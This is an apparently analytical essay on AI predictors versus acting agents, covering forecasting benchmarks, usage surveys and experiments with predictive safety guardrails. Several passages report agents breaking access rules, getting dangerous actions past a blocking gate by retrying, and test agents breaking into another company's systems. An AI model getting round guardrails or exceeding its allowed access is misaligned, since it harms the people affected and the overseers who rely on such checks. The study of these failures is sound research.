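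People can also trust a machine too much. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 45%. Because this was a laboratory test with deliberate errors, it shows how strongly a wrong suggestion can mislead a radiologist but not how often this happens in a hospital. MASAI's equal specificity in both groups suggests that false alarms from its program did not mislead the radiologists very often.

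Relying on advice may also weaken the skill needed to check it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to find growths during bowel examinations. In examinations without AI, their detection rate fell from about 28% before its introduction to 22% afterwards. The study was not randomised, and other things may have changed in the meantime. At Penda, by contrast, the share of visits in which the tool first gave a red warning fell from 45% to 35% during the 2025 study, which suggests that clinicians learned to avoid the problems it flagged.

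Trusting a prediction more does not help people who have no useful way to respond to it. Farmers in areas where the rains had already started could have believed their forecast completely and still been too late to change crops. Wisconsin's results may have a similar cause, if schools lacked the money or staff to help the pupils they had identified. But researchers cannot tell from comparing graduation rates alone whether counsellors ignored the warnings or had nothing effective to offer. They also have to record what people did after seeing the prediction, as Agweyu and colleagues did with the red warnings.

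### From narrow predictors to general ones

The program in MASAI answers the same question about the same kind of image every time, and doctors usually learn within a few years whether it was right. Researchers can therefore measure its accuracy on tens of thousands of cases before relying on it. People would ask a general predictor about matters that may have no earlier cases, and good results on mammograms are weak evidence of how accurate a general predictor would be on those matters.

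AI Consult comes closest to a general predictor, because GPT-4o was not a specialised medical model. But Penda had spent months adapting the instructions, thresholds and timing to its own clinics, so the trial tested the model together with these adaptations. Agweyu and colleagues treat their results as measuring one model at one time, since newer models may give better advice. The difficulties with timing and ignored warnings are more likely to last, because they come from how people work. However, clinicians may trust a general system that can discuss its reasons more than they trust a coloured bell, whether or not those reasons are good.

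Trials of this size can also miss rare but serious harms. The reviewers attributed none of the deaths and hospital stays in the Penda trial to the tool. When researchers see no harm among *n* independent cases, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate of harm is below about 3/*n*. For the 4,693 patients treated with the tool, that limit is about 1 in 1,560. Penda's clinics see more than 1,000 patients a day, so a rate just below the limit would mean a serious harm every day or two.

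A trial may also miss effects that appear only when everyone uses the same predictor. When farmers in 100 villages plant more cotton, the price hardly moves. If millions of farmers planted more after receiving the same forecast, the price might fall, and the forecast would be worth less to each of them than the trial suggested.

Forecasting contests can test general models on a much wider range of questions, but they measure accuracy, not whether people make better decisions. None of the trials described here compared an adviser with an agent that did the same job. The trials can help a clinic decide whether to give its staff a prediction, but they don't show whether its patients would be better off if the software acted on that prediction.

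## Experiments on language models that predict and act

Researchers can run a language model on the same task many times and change one thing about its setup, which they cannot do with a judge or a farmer. Some experiments let a forecasting system search for information and test whether its forecasts improve. Others give an agent predictions of what its actions would cause and test whether it acts better.

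### How well AI systems forecast

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which people and AI systems answer the same questions about future events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question. A gap that small could easily arise by chance, so the result doesn't show that either team was better. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team had lost by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still finished above every AI system in the summer 2026 tournament.

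An AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. A writer who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen compares such results, in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), to exhibition matches, which don't prove that AI systems are the equals of people.

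The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a regularly updated test of forecasting. According to Hindustan Times, the institute's analysis in July 2026 suggested that AI systems had matched superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records. The August survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) still ranked human experts ahead on ForecastBench, probably because it relied on older results.

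Prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices serve as probabilities, are harder to beat. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) report that their system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, matched superforecasters on ForecastBench but did slightly worse than market prices on 1,610 other questions. Combining its forecasts with the prices gave better results than the prices alone, so the system added some information. All the models that Tao, Li and Fan (2026) tested in *ForecastGym* also trailed the market.

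Some companies make money from such bets anyway. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch's system had gained 6% since June on a portfolio of $100,000. A system can be less accurate than the market overall and still profit, because it can choose to bet only on the questions where the price looks most wrong. Luck may also explain some of the gains, and people who lose money this way seldom publicise it.

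AI systems have been weaker at conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. People need such forecasts when they choose between actions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on them about a year before the post, and that the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts the blogger spoke to thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters. A system's tournament rank may therefore overstate how much it would help someone decide.

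### What search adds to a forecast

Most of these forecasters are ordinary language models in a scaffold that does research. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the Astral Codex Ten blogger asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes, the system had read 16 websites and started three subagents, which are further model runs that each handle part of the task. After five minutes, it gave a probability of 7%, with reasons such as the large number of viruses that cause colds.

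In the Bridgewater system, several agents research a question separately, each choosing its next search based on what it has already found. A supervisor program then looks for disagreements between the agents and runs more searches to resolve them. Alur and colleagues report that this adaptive search works far better than the fixed searches of earlier systems. Single runs were too erratic to match superforecasters, so some of the system's accuracy comes from combining many runs.

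*Hindcast* (2026) compared nine models with and without access to an archive of documents that predate each forecast. It scored them with the Brier score, the average squared error of the stated probabilities. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The archive improved the scores of eight models. Qwen3-32B's score, for example, fell from 0.234 to 0.179. The benefit was greatest on questions that the archive covered well, where the typical model's accuracy rose by 14 percentage points.

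The accuracy of a model's forecasts depends heavily on the quality of the documents it is given. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that a small forecasting model was right 86% to 94% of the time when its news passages mentioned the correct answer, and about 30% of the time when they did not. Part of this gap may be due to easier questions, since journalists are more likely to name an outcome that already looks probable. Tao and colleagues avoided this problem by recording what four commercial search services returned for 150 open questions and later giving different models the same saved results. Changing the search service moved a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the models.

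Search does not improve every kind of prediction. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), models predicted how well language models would score on new tests. With access to the scientific literature, GPT-5's error fell only from 14.7 to 14.0, and Qwen3-32B's rose from 19.6 to 20.8. GPT-5 searched about three times as often as Qwen3 and used more varied queries, so some of the benefit depends on how well a model searches.

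These results support a modest version of Branwen's claim that systems that can act will also predict better. A forecaster that can look things up usually does better than one that can't, and one that chooses its own searches seems to do better still. But the only action in these experiments is reading, so the systems are still predictors. None of them ran experiments, which should bring the largest gains if the argument from active learning is right.

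### Practice on past questions

Developers can also improve a forecaster by using questions whose answers are already known. Hindustan Times describes how startups give their systems a snapshot of the information available before a past event, change the instructions or the data, and see whether the forecast improves. A person who remembers the event can't practise on it this way.

Resolved questions can also correct a consistent bias. Alur and colleagues found that language models hedge, giving perhaps 0.6 to an event that deserves 0.85. They correct this with Platt scaling, which turns a forecast *p* into a new forecast *q* by

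logit(*q*) = *a* × logit(*p*) + *b*.

Developers can choose *a* and *b* to fit past outcomes. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 0, a forecast of 0.7 becomes about 0.84 and one of 0.3 becomes about 0.16. Alur and colleagues report large gains from simple corrections that push forecasts away from 0.5.

It is hard to tell how much practice adds beyond such corrections, because companies tend to change the model, the searches and the instructions together. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* describes the evidence for AI forecasters as mixed for this reason and recommends testing each component separately. Tests on past questions can also overstate a system's accuracy if its search tool finds documents written after the event. The researchers who asked GPT-5 to predict test scores stopped using its built-in web search because about 70% of the papers containing the answers could be identified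 through it.

### Assistants that became worse at predicting text

Alur and colleagues suspect that models hedge because developers train them on human ratings to be good assistants. An earlier experiment suggested that such training damages prediction more generally. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, compared base models, which had only learned to predict text, with assistants that developers had made from them by training on human ratings. They measured each model's perplexity,

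perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*),

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and a better predictor has a lower one.

The assistants were worse than the base models at predicting web pages, scientific papers, news and even conversations with assistants. They still did worse after Li and colleagues trained both kinds of model further on the same texts, so the decline was not easy to undo.

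To find out why, Li and colleagues had models write 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. On average, the most common ten-word sequence appeared in 60% of an assistant's answers to a prompt. When asked to explain gene editing, an assistant repeated several phrases, which Li and colleagues call anchor spans, in the same order in many of its answers and varied the text between them. The base model's answers had no such pattern. A model that predicts other people's documents has to allow for everything they might have written. Li and colleagues propose that a model can write a long, coherent answer of its own only if it can rely on what it will write later, so training concentrates probability on a few dependable phrases.

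If this explanation is right, some conflict between acting and predicting may be unavoidable in a single model of fixed size. Li and colleagues suggest using a separate predictor and agent together. But they tested only one way of making assistants, and only on models from the Llama 2 and OLMo families, which are now old. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on current models. Predicting text is also different from predicting events, and forecasters built on ChatGPT and Claude perform well, so assistant training need not ruin a model's forecasts. The errors differ too, since Li's assistants were very sure of their own next words, while the models that Alur and colleagues studied were not sure enough about events.

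### Training an agent to predict

The opposite approach is to train an agent to predict what its actions will do, in the hope that it will act better. Che, Yan and colleagues tested this in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026), using a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. They rewarded one copy of the model for correctly predicting what it would observe next. They rewarded a second copy for predicting real observations from other moments, so it learned to make wrong predictions. They gave a third copy random rewards.

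| Training | Correct predictions | Tasks completed, with a list of possible actions | Tasks completed, without the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 0.02% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 9.0% |
| Wrong observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 14.5% |
| Random rewards | 52.8% | 30.4% | 14.3% |

When the agents were given a list of possible actions, the one trained on wrong observations kept about 89% of the improvement, and the one trained with random rewards kept 73%. Without the list, both did better than the agent that had learned to predict correctly. Che and colleagues found that all the trained agents compared more options and repeated themselves less, which probably explains most of the improvement.

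Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that succeeds at long tasks must contain accurate predictions. Che and colleagues' agents still failed at most tasks, so their results don't contradict that theorem. But the results do show that an agent can improve considerably without predicting better, so researchers can't credit a gain to better prediction just because the training involved predicting.

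### Agents that ignore or misuse good predictions

An agent can also get predictions from a separate system. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that can process images, giving them an exact copy of the environment they had to act in. The tasks included moving through rooms, controlling a robot arm and pushing boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban. An agent could try an action in the copy, see what happened, and then decide whether to do it for real.

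Six of the nine models did worse on average with the copy than without it, and one did equally well either way. Llama-4-Maverick's success rate fell from 35% to 27%, while GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini improved by only one or two percentage points. Llama-4-Maverick used the copy in nearly every task, but GPT-5 used it in only 21%. When Qian and colleagues required every agent to try its actions in the copy first, performance fell further.

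The models used the copy badly. Many kept trying actions in it and revising their plans without making progress, or misread what they saw. In the published procedure, each trial in the copy also counts towards the limit on steps, so some agents may have run out of steps. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Still, the predictions were perfect, so better predictions could not have helped these agents.

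### Predictions that can block an action

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and focused on safety. In one set of tasks, agents did digital work, such as filing reports, under rules about which tools and information they could use. In the other, they did simulated household jobs with hazards such as water near electricity.

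Each agent worked under three arrangements. In the first, it acted without outside predictions. In the second, it could query a predictor about an action and ignore the answer. In the third, a gate checked its actions and blocked those that the predictor rated too risky. After a block, the agent received an explanation and proposed another action, which the gate also checked. The predictor was a language model, normally the same one that ran the agent. All scores in the table run from 0 to 100, and "safe success" is the percentage of household runs in which the agent finished the job and passed the safety checks.

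| Agent | Predictions | Digital: safety adherence | Digital: task completion | Household: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | None | 76.8 | 83.6 | 23.0 |
| | Optional | 73.4 | 84.4 | 24.2 |
| | Blocking | 85.1 | 82.4 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | None | 69.5 | 88.1 | 20.4 |
| | Optional | 70.1 | 88.2 | 20.0 |
| | Blocking | 72.2 | 88.2 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | None | 64.4 | 85.7 | 28.3 |
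| | Optional | 62.5 | 84.2 | 28.9 |
| | Blocking | 74.5 | 77.3 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | None | 72.5 | 89.8 | 27.5 |
| | Optional | 75.1 | 83.3 | 22.0 |
| | Blocking | 78.3 | 85.2 | 26.0 |

In the digital tasks, blocking made all four agents safer. GPT-5.6-Terra's safety score rose from 72.5 to 78.3, but its task completion fell from 89.8 to 85.2. GLM had the largest rise in safety and the largest fall in completion, while Gemini's completion did not fall. In the household tasks, only Gemini became clearly safer.

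Zhao and colleagues give no margins of error, but their results roughly show how much scores vary when predictions play no part. Terra never used the optional predictor in the household tasks, yet its safe success was 5.5 points lower when the predictor was available. This drop must be due to chance or to the mention of the tool in Terra's instructions. In the digital tasks, Qwen's safety score without predictions ranged from 76.8 to 78.8 across three sets of runs. The gains from predictions in these tasks are well above that variation for Qwen, GLM and Terra, but Gemini's gain of 2.7 points is doubtful.

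Predictions helped agents little when consulting the predictor was optional. Agents consulted it in 25% to 47% of digital tasks and usually changed their next action afterwards, but they turned an unsafe action into a safe one at most 20% of the time. Some agents treated a low risk score as permission. One asked the predictor about a compliance report it had already prepared, received a risk score of zero and filed the report. The evaluators found that the agent had broken a rule about access to information.

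Blocking also used many more tokens, the pieces of text a model reads or writes. The average digital task took about 135,000 tokens without predictions and 850,000 with blocking, or 6.3 times as many. In the household tasks, blocking roughly tripled the number.

### Risks several steps ahead

Zhao and colleagues also tested seven predictors on recorded runs. They asked each predictor whether the current action was risky and whether later ones would be, up to five actions ahead in the digital tasks. Many predictors had high accuracy but missed many of the risky actions. If only 5% of actions are risky, a predictor that never gives a warning is right 95% of the time but useless as a guardrail. A better measure is recall, the share of risky actions that a predictor catches.

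Several predictors had much lower recall for later actions than for the current one, though recall did not fall steadily with each further step. Predicting later harm is difficult partly because the predictor has to guess both what the agent will do and whether it will be dangerous. For example, publishing a report may be safe or harmful depending on whether the agent first removes people's names, which it may not have decided yet. A guardrail that checks one action at a time can therefore approve a series of steps that leads to harm.

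### Warnings without their explanations

In another test, Zhao and colleagues altered the predictor's feedback in the digital tasks by deleting the explanation, replacing it with irrelevant text or meaningless filler, or garbling its key words. Qwen's safety score rose from 85.1 with normal feedback to 88.6 with irrelevant text, but its task completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9.

This is plausible because all four changes left intact the predictor's judgement of whether the action was risky, so the gate could still block dangerous actions. But the agent no longer received an explanation of what was wrong with them, which made it harder to propose an acceptable alternative. The effect also varied by model, and Gemini became less safe when its explanations were missing, irrelevant or garbled.

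A fifth change reversed the gate's judgement, so that it tended to block safe actions and allow risky ones. Qwen's safety score rose to 90.1, but its task completion fell sharply to 13.7. Gemini scored 100 for safety and completed almost nothing. Because most actions are safe, the reversed gate blocked most of them, which left the agents few chances to break rules. A safety score alone is therefore not enough to establish whether a guardrail distinguishes risky actions from safe ones.

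Zhao and colleagues also replaced the prediction with the real result of trying the action in a sealed copy of the environment. Qwen and GLM were about as safe as they were with ordinary predictions. Gemini's safety score rose from 72.2 to 82.4, and it completed slightly more tasks. Knowing exactly what the next action will do can therefore greatly help some agents, but all three still broke rules.

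### Using a predictor as a guardrail

These experiments favour letting a predictor block actions over relying on an agent to take its advice. Blocking works even if the agent ignores or misunderstands the prediction. But the predictor still has to judge the risk correctly each time the agent tries again. In one household task, the predictor blocked an agent from pouring water near a live power strip and told it to switch the strip off first. The simulator did not allow that, so the agent proposed pouring again. This time the predictor put the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, so the agent poured the water and failed the safety check.

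An agent can get a dangerous action past even a fairly good gate by trying repeatedly. If a gate wrongly allows a dangerous action 10% of the time, and its errors are independent, an agent that proposes ten versions of the action has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting at least one through. Developers could reduce this risk by limiting the number of attempts or by making the gate stricter after each block, but both would leave more tasks unfinished.

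The predictors in Zhao and colleagues' study were ordinary language models, not Scientist AIs. Most used the same model as the agent they checked, so they probably missed some of the same risks. A predictor trained to give accurate probabilities of harm, as Bengio and colleagues intend, might catch more of the risky actions. It would still have to predict what an agent will do several steps later, and its operators would still have to accept somewhat slower work and fewer completed tasks.

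## Surveys and usage records on the demand for agents

The argument that people will prefer agents to advisers depends mostly on reasoning about speed and convenience. Researchers can test it with surveys, which measure what people say they want, and with usage records, which measure what they do. These may not match, since a worker who wants to automate a task may never hand it over, and a programmer who lets an agent run freely may only have kept the default setting.

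### What workers say they want

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks that people do on computers. For tasks from their own job, workers rated from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely") how much they would want an AI system to do the whole task if it could. Before answering, they considered whether they enjoyed the task and whether they feared losing their job.

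Workers' average rating of how much they wanted a task automated was above 3, or "moderately", for 46.1% of tasks. Most of those averages show moderate interest rather than eagerness, since only 7% of all tasks averaged 4 or more. Another 6% averaged 2 or less. The averages also hide disagreement between workers. The most common reason for wanting automation, given in 69% of the responses that rated it 3 or higher, was to free up time for more valuable work.

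Workers were less willing to hand over tasks they enjoyed or associated with losing their job, although both links were modest. In arts, design and media, only 17% of tasks averaged above 3. One participant wanted AI to take over the tedious parts of the workflow but added, "No content creation."

Shao and colleagues also asked workers how much collaboration with the AI system each task would need. In 47 of the 104 occupations, the most common answer was the middle level, which the researchers call an equal partnership. Only editors mostly chose the highest level of human involvement. AI experts rated the same tasks, and workers chose more human involvement than the experts thought necessary for 47.5% of them and less for about 26%.

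The question was about what a task would need, but Shao and colleagues treat the answers as what workers want. Someone who expects an AI system to make mistakes might answer "considerable collaboration" without wanting to be involved at all. Among the workers who voiced worries about AI, 45% doubted its accuracy or reliability, and 16% felt it lacked human qualities. More reliable systems could persuade the first group, but not an illustrator who wants to do the drawing personally.

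The answers date from early 2025, and Shao and colleagues warn that workers may not have known what AI systems could do. They also compared the answers with usage records for the chatbot Claude from that winter. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of its use. Those occupations may employ few people, but the gap is a reason not to treat usage records as a measure of what workers in general want.

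People who already use AI often want both help and automation. Anthropic, which makes Claude, asked its users what they hoped an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years (*Economic Index June 2026 report*, 2026). In a sample of about 9,700, over half described some form of meaningful work alongside AI, and just over half hoped AI would take over tedious work. About 30% of the respondents had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American employees, and Anthropic left out infrequent users. The sample is therefore weak evidence about people who tried Claude and disliked it.

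### What firms report

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey. It defines agents as systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. At organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% of respondents said they were scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%.

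Chatbots, which mostly answer and advise, are still more widespread than agents. About 47% of respondents said their organisations were scaling chatbots across the enterprise, compared with about 20% for agents.

The share of respondents who credited AI with any contribution to operating profit stayed at 37%. Some firms may still have made progress, because a firm whose gain grew from 1% of profit to 4% would be counted the same way in both years. But the share who credited AI with a significant effect and at least 5% of profit was also steady, at about 6%. Individual users were more positive, with 80% saying AI had made them more productive and half saying it helped them make better decisions. Those answers cover AI tools in general, so they don't show how much of the benefit came from agents.

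About 44% of those who answered the questions about their own work were top executives, who may know their firm's plans better than its daily practice. McKinsey also sells advice on adopting AI, so it benefits if readers conclude that their competitors are adopting agents and that most firms need help to profit from them.

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, suggests one reason profits may lag. The most valuable uses often required companies to reorganise jobs and workplaces around AI. Reorganising takes time, so larger profits could still come, but the survey does not show them yet.

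### What users hand over

Anthropic publishes some of the most detailed records of how people use AI. It sells a chatbot and agents, so it has an interest in showing both that people delegate work successfully and that they remain in charge.

Anthropic's Economic Index divides conversations into automation and augmentation. In automation, the user hands Claude a task with little further input, as in "translate this document". In augmentation, the user works through the task with Claude, learns from it or asks it to check something. This distinction differs from the one between agents and advisers, because a translation in a chat window counts as automation even though Claude only returns text and the user decides what to do with it.

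In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) reported that augmentation had risen slightly on its chat site by February. People who had signed up at least six months earlier went back and forth with Claude more and delegated less than newer users. This goes against the idea that people delegate more as they learn to trust a system. But coding work was moving from the chat site to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so the chat records miss much of the growth in delegation.

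The June edition, the newest as of late November, compares the two products. Anthropic had a model rate, from 1 to 5, how much Claude decided for itself in each conversation. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, a related product for office tasks. About two thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more to Claude Code when doing the same kind of work. For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post had one human prompt.

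A gap of 0.26 points remained when both products ran on Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet models. How much people delegate therefore seems to depend on the product as well as the model. People who want to delegate may be the ones who choose Claude Code, so the comparison cannot show how much the product changes what they do.

Even in Claude Code, users keep some decisions for themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 sessions. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Claude took about ten actions per prompt on average.

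People who knew more about the task handed over more work at a time. An expert's prompt led to about 12 actions, and a novice's to about five. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users at the intermediate level and above. Verified success required evidence such as passing tests, but Anthropic could not see whether anyone later used the code. Anthropic also left out sessions that run without a person present, so people's share of decisions across all use of Claude Code is probably lower than in the sessions it studied.

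### Approving and interrupting

Claude Code originally asked for permission before each action by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Anthropic suspects that many users approve single commands without reading them. The approval rate alone can't prove this, since most commands are routine and safe. But the difference between the two rates fits the division of decisions described above, in which people care more about what the agent will do than how it does it.

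Many users had already stopped approving every step. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or told Claude not to ask again about a type of command. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default for individual and team plans, so most actions go ahead without a person's approval. Usage records from after this change will be weaker evidence of what people want, because many users never change a default.

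Experienced users also tend to give agents more autonomy. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, in an earlier study by Anthropic, new users let Claude Code run without approving individual steps in about 20% of sessions. *Measuring agent autonomy*, jc-aiwiki's summary of the same study, puts the figure at over 40% for users with at least 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%. The two changes are consistent, because users who let the agent run have to interrupt it to stop it, rather than refusing to approve the next step.

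Growing trust may not explain all of this change. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints part of Anthropic's study, notes that new users start with manual approval and may just be adjusting the settings to their preferences. People who disliked working with an agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

People mostly delegated short pieces of work to Claude. The median turn, the time Claude works between two user messages, lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, only the very longest turns grew much, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

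### More code in one company

Programmers use agents more than any other group, so researchers can look to programming for evidence of what users gain. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of doubling their pull requests within a year by using AI. A pull request is a set of changes to a program that an engineer submits for others to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the company's records of 802 developers. By April 2026, the monthly average per active developer had risen from 21.2 pull requests to 44.3, slightly more than double.

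Other changes at the company may explain some of this, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer began using AI, and measured the change against colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate, from this method, is that AI use multiplied output by 1.46. Two other methods, which compare developers only with colleagues who had not yet adopted AI, gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, either of which could be due to chance. He and colleagues think those methods understate a gain that grows with use.

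The developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. But the company was an unusually favourable case, with no limits on spending for AI tools and many new programs to work on. In code repositories created before 2022, the gain was only about 12% and could be due to chance. The researchers regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry. In the earlier studies they review, results ranged from developers working 19% slower with AI to finishing isolated tasks 56% faster.

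Checking did not keep up with writing. The number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| A review by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise, so quality did not suddenly collapse. But that measure would not capture faults that appear slowly or code that becomes harder to maintain. Review was also thin outside this company. In the open-source projects studied in *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the merged pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

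### Why more code need not mean more products

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

A simple model shows how both figures could be true. Suppose a team can write 10 changes a week, review 13 and test 15. Each change has to pass through all three steps, so

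changes released = min(written, reviewed, tested).

At first the team releases 10 changes a week. An agent then raises the number of changes written by 180%, to 28. The team can review only 13, so it releases 30% more than before, and the other 15 join a backlog each week. The team could release more by reviewing less carefully, as the company that He and colleagues studied partly did, but to release more than 15 a week it would also have to test less.

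If the same people do all the steps one after another, Amdahl's law applies instead. Making the writing 2.8 times as fast would speed up the whole process by 30% if writing took up about 36% of the time, since

1 / (0.64 + 0.36/2.8) ≈ 1.3.

These calculations illustrate the mechanism but do not show that it explains the finding. Each release may contain more than before, in which case a count of releases understates the gain. Some of the additional code may also be worth less than the code people wrote without AI. In an earlier survey of its engineers and researchers, Anthropic found that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not otherwise have been done. This work included useful experiments, but also tools that were just nice to have.

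Anthropic's employees face the same pressure on their attention. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, the agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person. The share of sessions devoted to setting up and supervising agents rose from 10% to 22% between autumn 2025 and spring 2026.

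Output also grew much faster in coding than in most other work. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that between December 2025 and May 2026, code changes submitted per engineer at Anthropic grew 5.1-fold, while deals closed per salesperson grew 1.7-fold. Anthropic was also growing quickly in those months, so some of the additional deals may have come from customers who wanted to buy anyway.

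### The missing comparison with an adviser

None of these records shows what the same people would have achieved with an equally capable adviser. The study by He and colleagues compared developers who used AI with the same developers before they used it, and with coworkers who used none. Asking a model for code, reading the answer and pasting it into a program would have produced some of the same gain.

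Anthropic comes closest to a useful comparison, reporting that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests than those who don't. But both groups use an agent, and the settings differ only in whether a person approves its steps. Users also chose the setting themselves, so more productive users may have been more likely to choose auto mode.

In the software team example, an adviser that raised the number of changes written from 10 to 13 would lead to as many releases as the agent that raised it to 28. The agent would be more useful only if the team could also review and test faster. It might still save the programmers time, which they could spend on reviewing. Whether an agent is more useful than an adviser therefore depends partly on which step is slowest, which differs between teams.

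A company could measure the difference directly by giving half its engineers, chosen at random, a version of the same model that explains and drafts but cannot edit files or run commands. Several months later, it could count the working features each group had delivered. The trial would have to run long enough for faults to appear, and researchers would have to repeat it outside programming, where results are harder to test.

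### Why developers build agents

Developers say they want agents that can work longer on their own. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it argued that the change lets Claude work for hours on large tasks and spares users constant interruptions. It had also tested whether auto mode's automated check was as safe as approval by an average user.

The research organisation METR measures the length of the tasks that a model completes successfully half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need for them. This "time horizon" was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable because its current tasks can't measure them well. The horizon describes how hard a task is for a person, not how long a model runs. Anthropic compared an earlier value of about five hours with the much shorter stretches of work in its usage records,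 and concluded that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. However, METR's figure is for a 50% success rate, and a user who has to deal with the failures has good reason to delegate shorter tasks.

Revenue is another reason, though Anthropic didn't mention it when announcing auto mode. Agents use far more tokens than a conversation does, and AI companies charge for tokens directly or through subscriptions. In the June Economic Index, work conversations about building apps used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth as many. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose by a factor of only about 1.7 over the same months, so spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. The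 tool may still have been worth the money, since $856 is far less than an engineer's monthly salary.

Developers also want agents for their own research. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which works under human direction on well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic tracks its progress with an R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work*, the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude does from start to finish under supervision rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

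Both companies measured these results themselves, and both benefit if investors and customers believe that their systems are improving quickly. The statements are still clear evidence of what the companies want. An adviser could suggest the same experiments, but people would still have to write the code, run it and decide what to try next, so a company that wants its research to continue while its staff are asleep needs an agent.

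## What happened in 2026 when systems acted and when laboratories held them back

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used AI agents to rewrite a large program in another programming language in 11 days. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused some of its work and later shelved a new model.

### Rewriting Bun

Sumner created Bun, a widely used program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner now works there. He used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model for much of the project.

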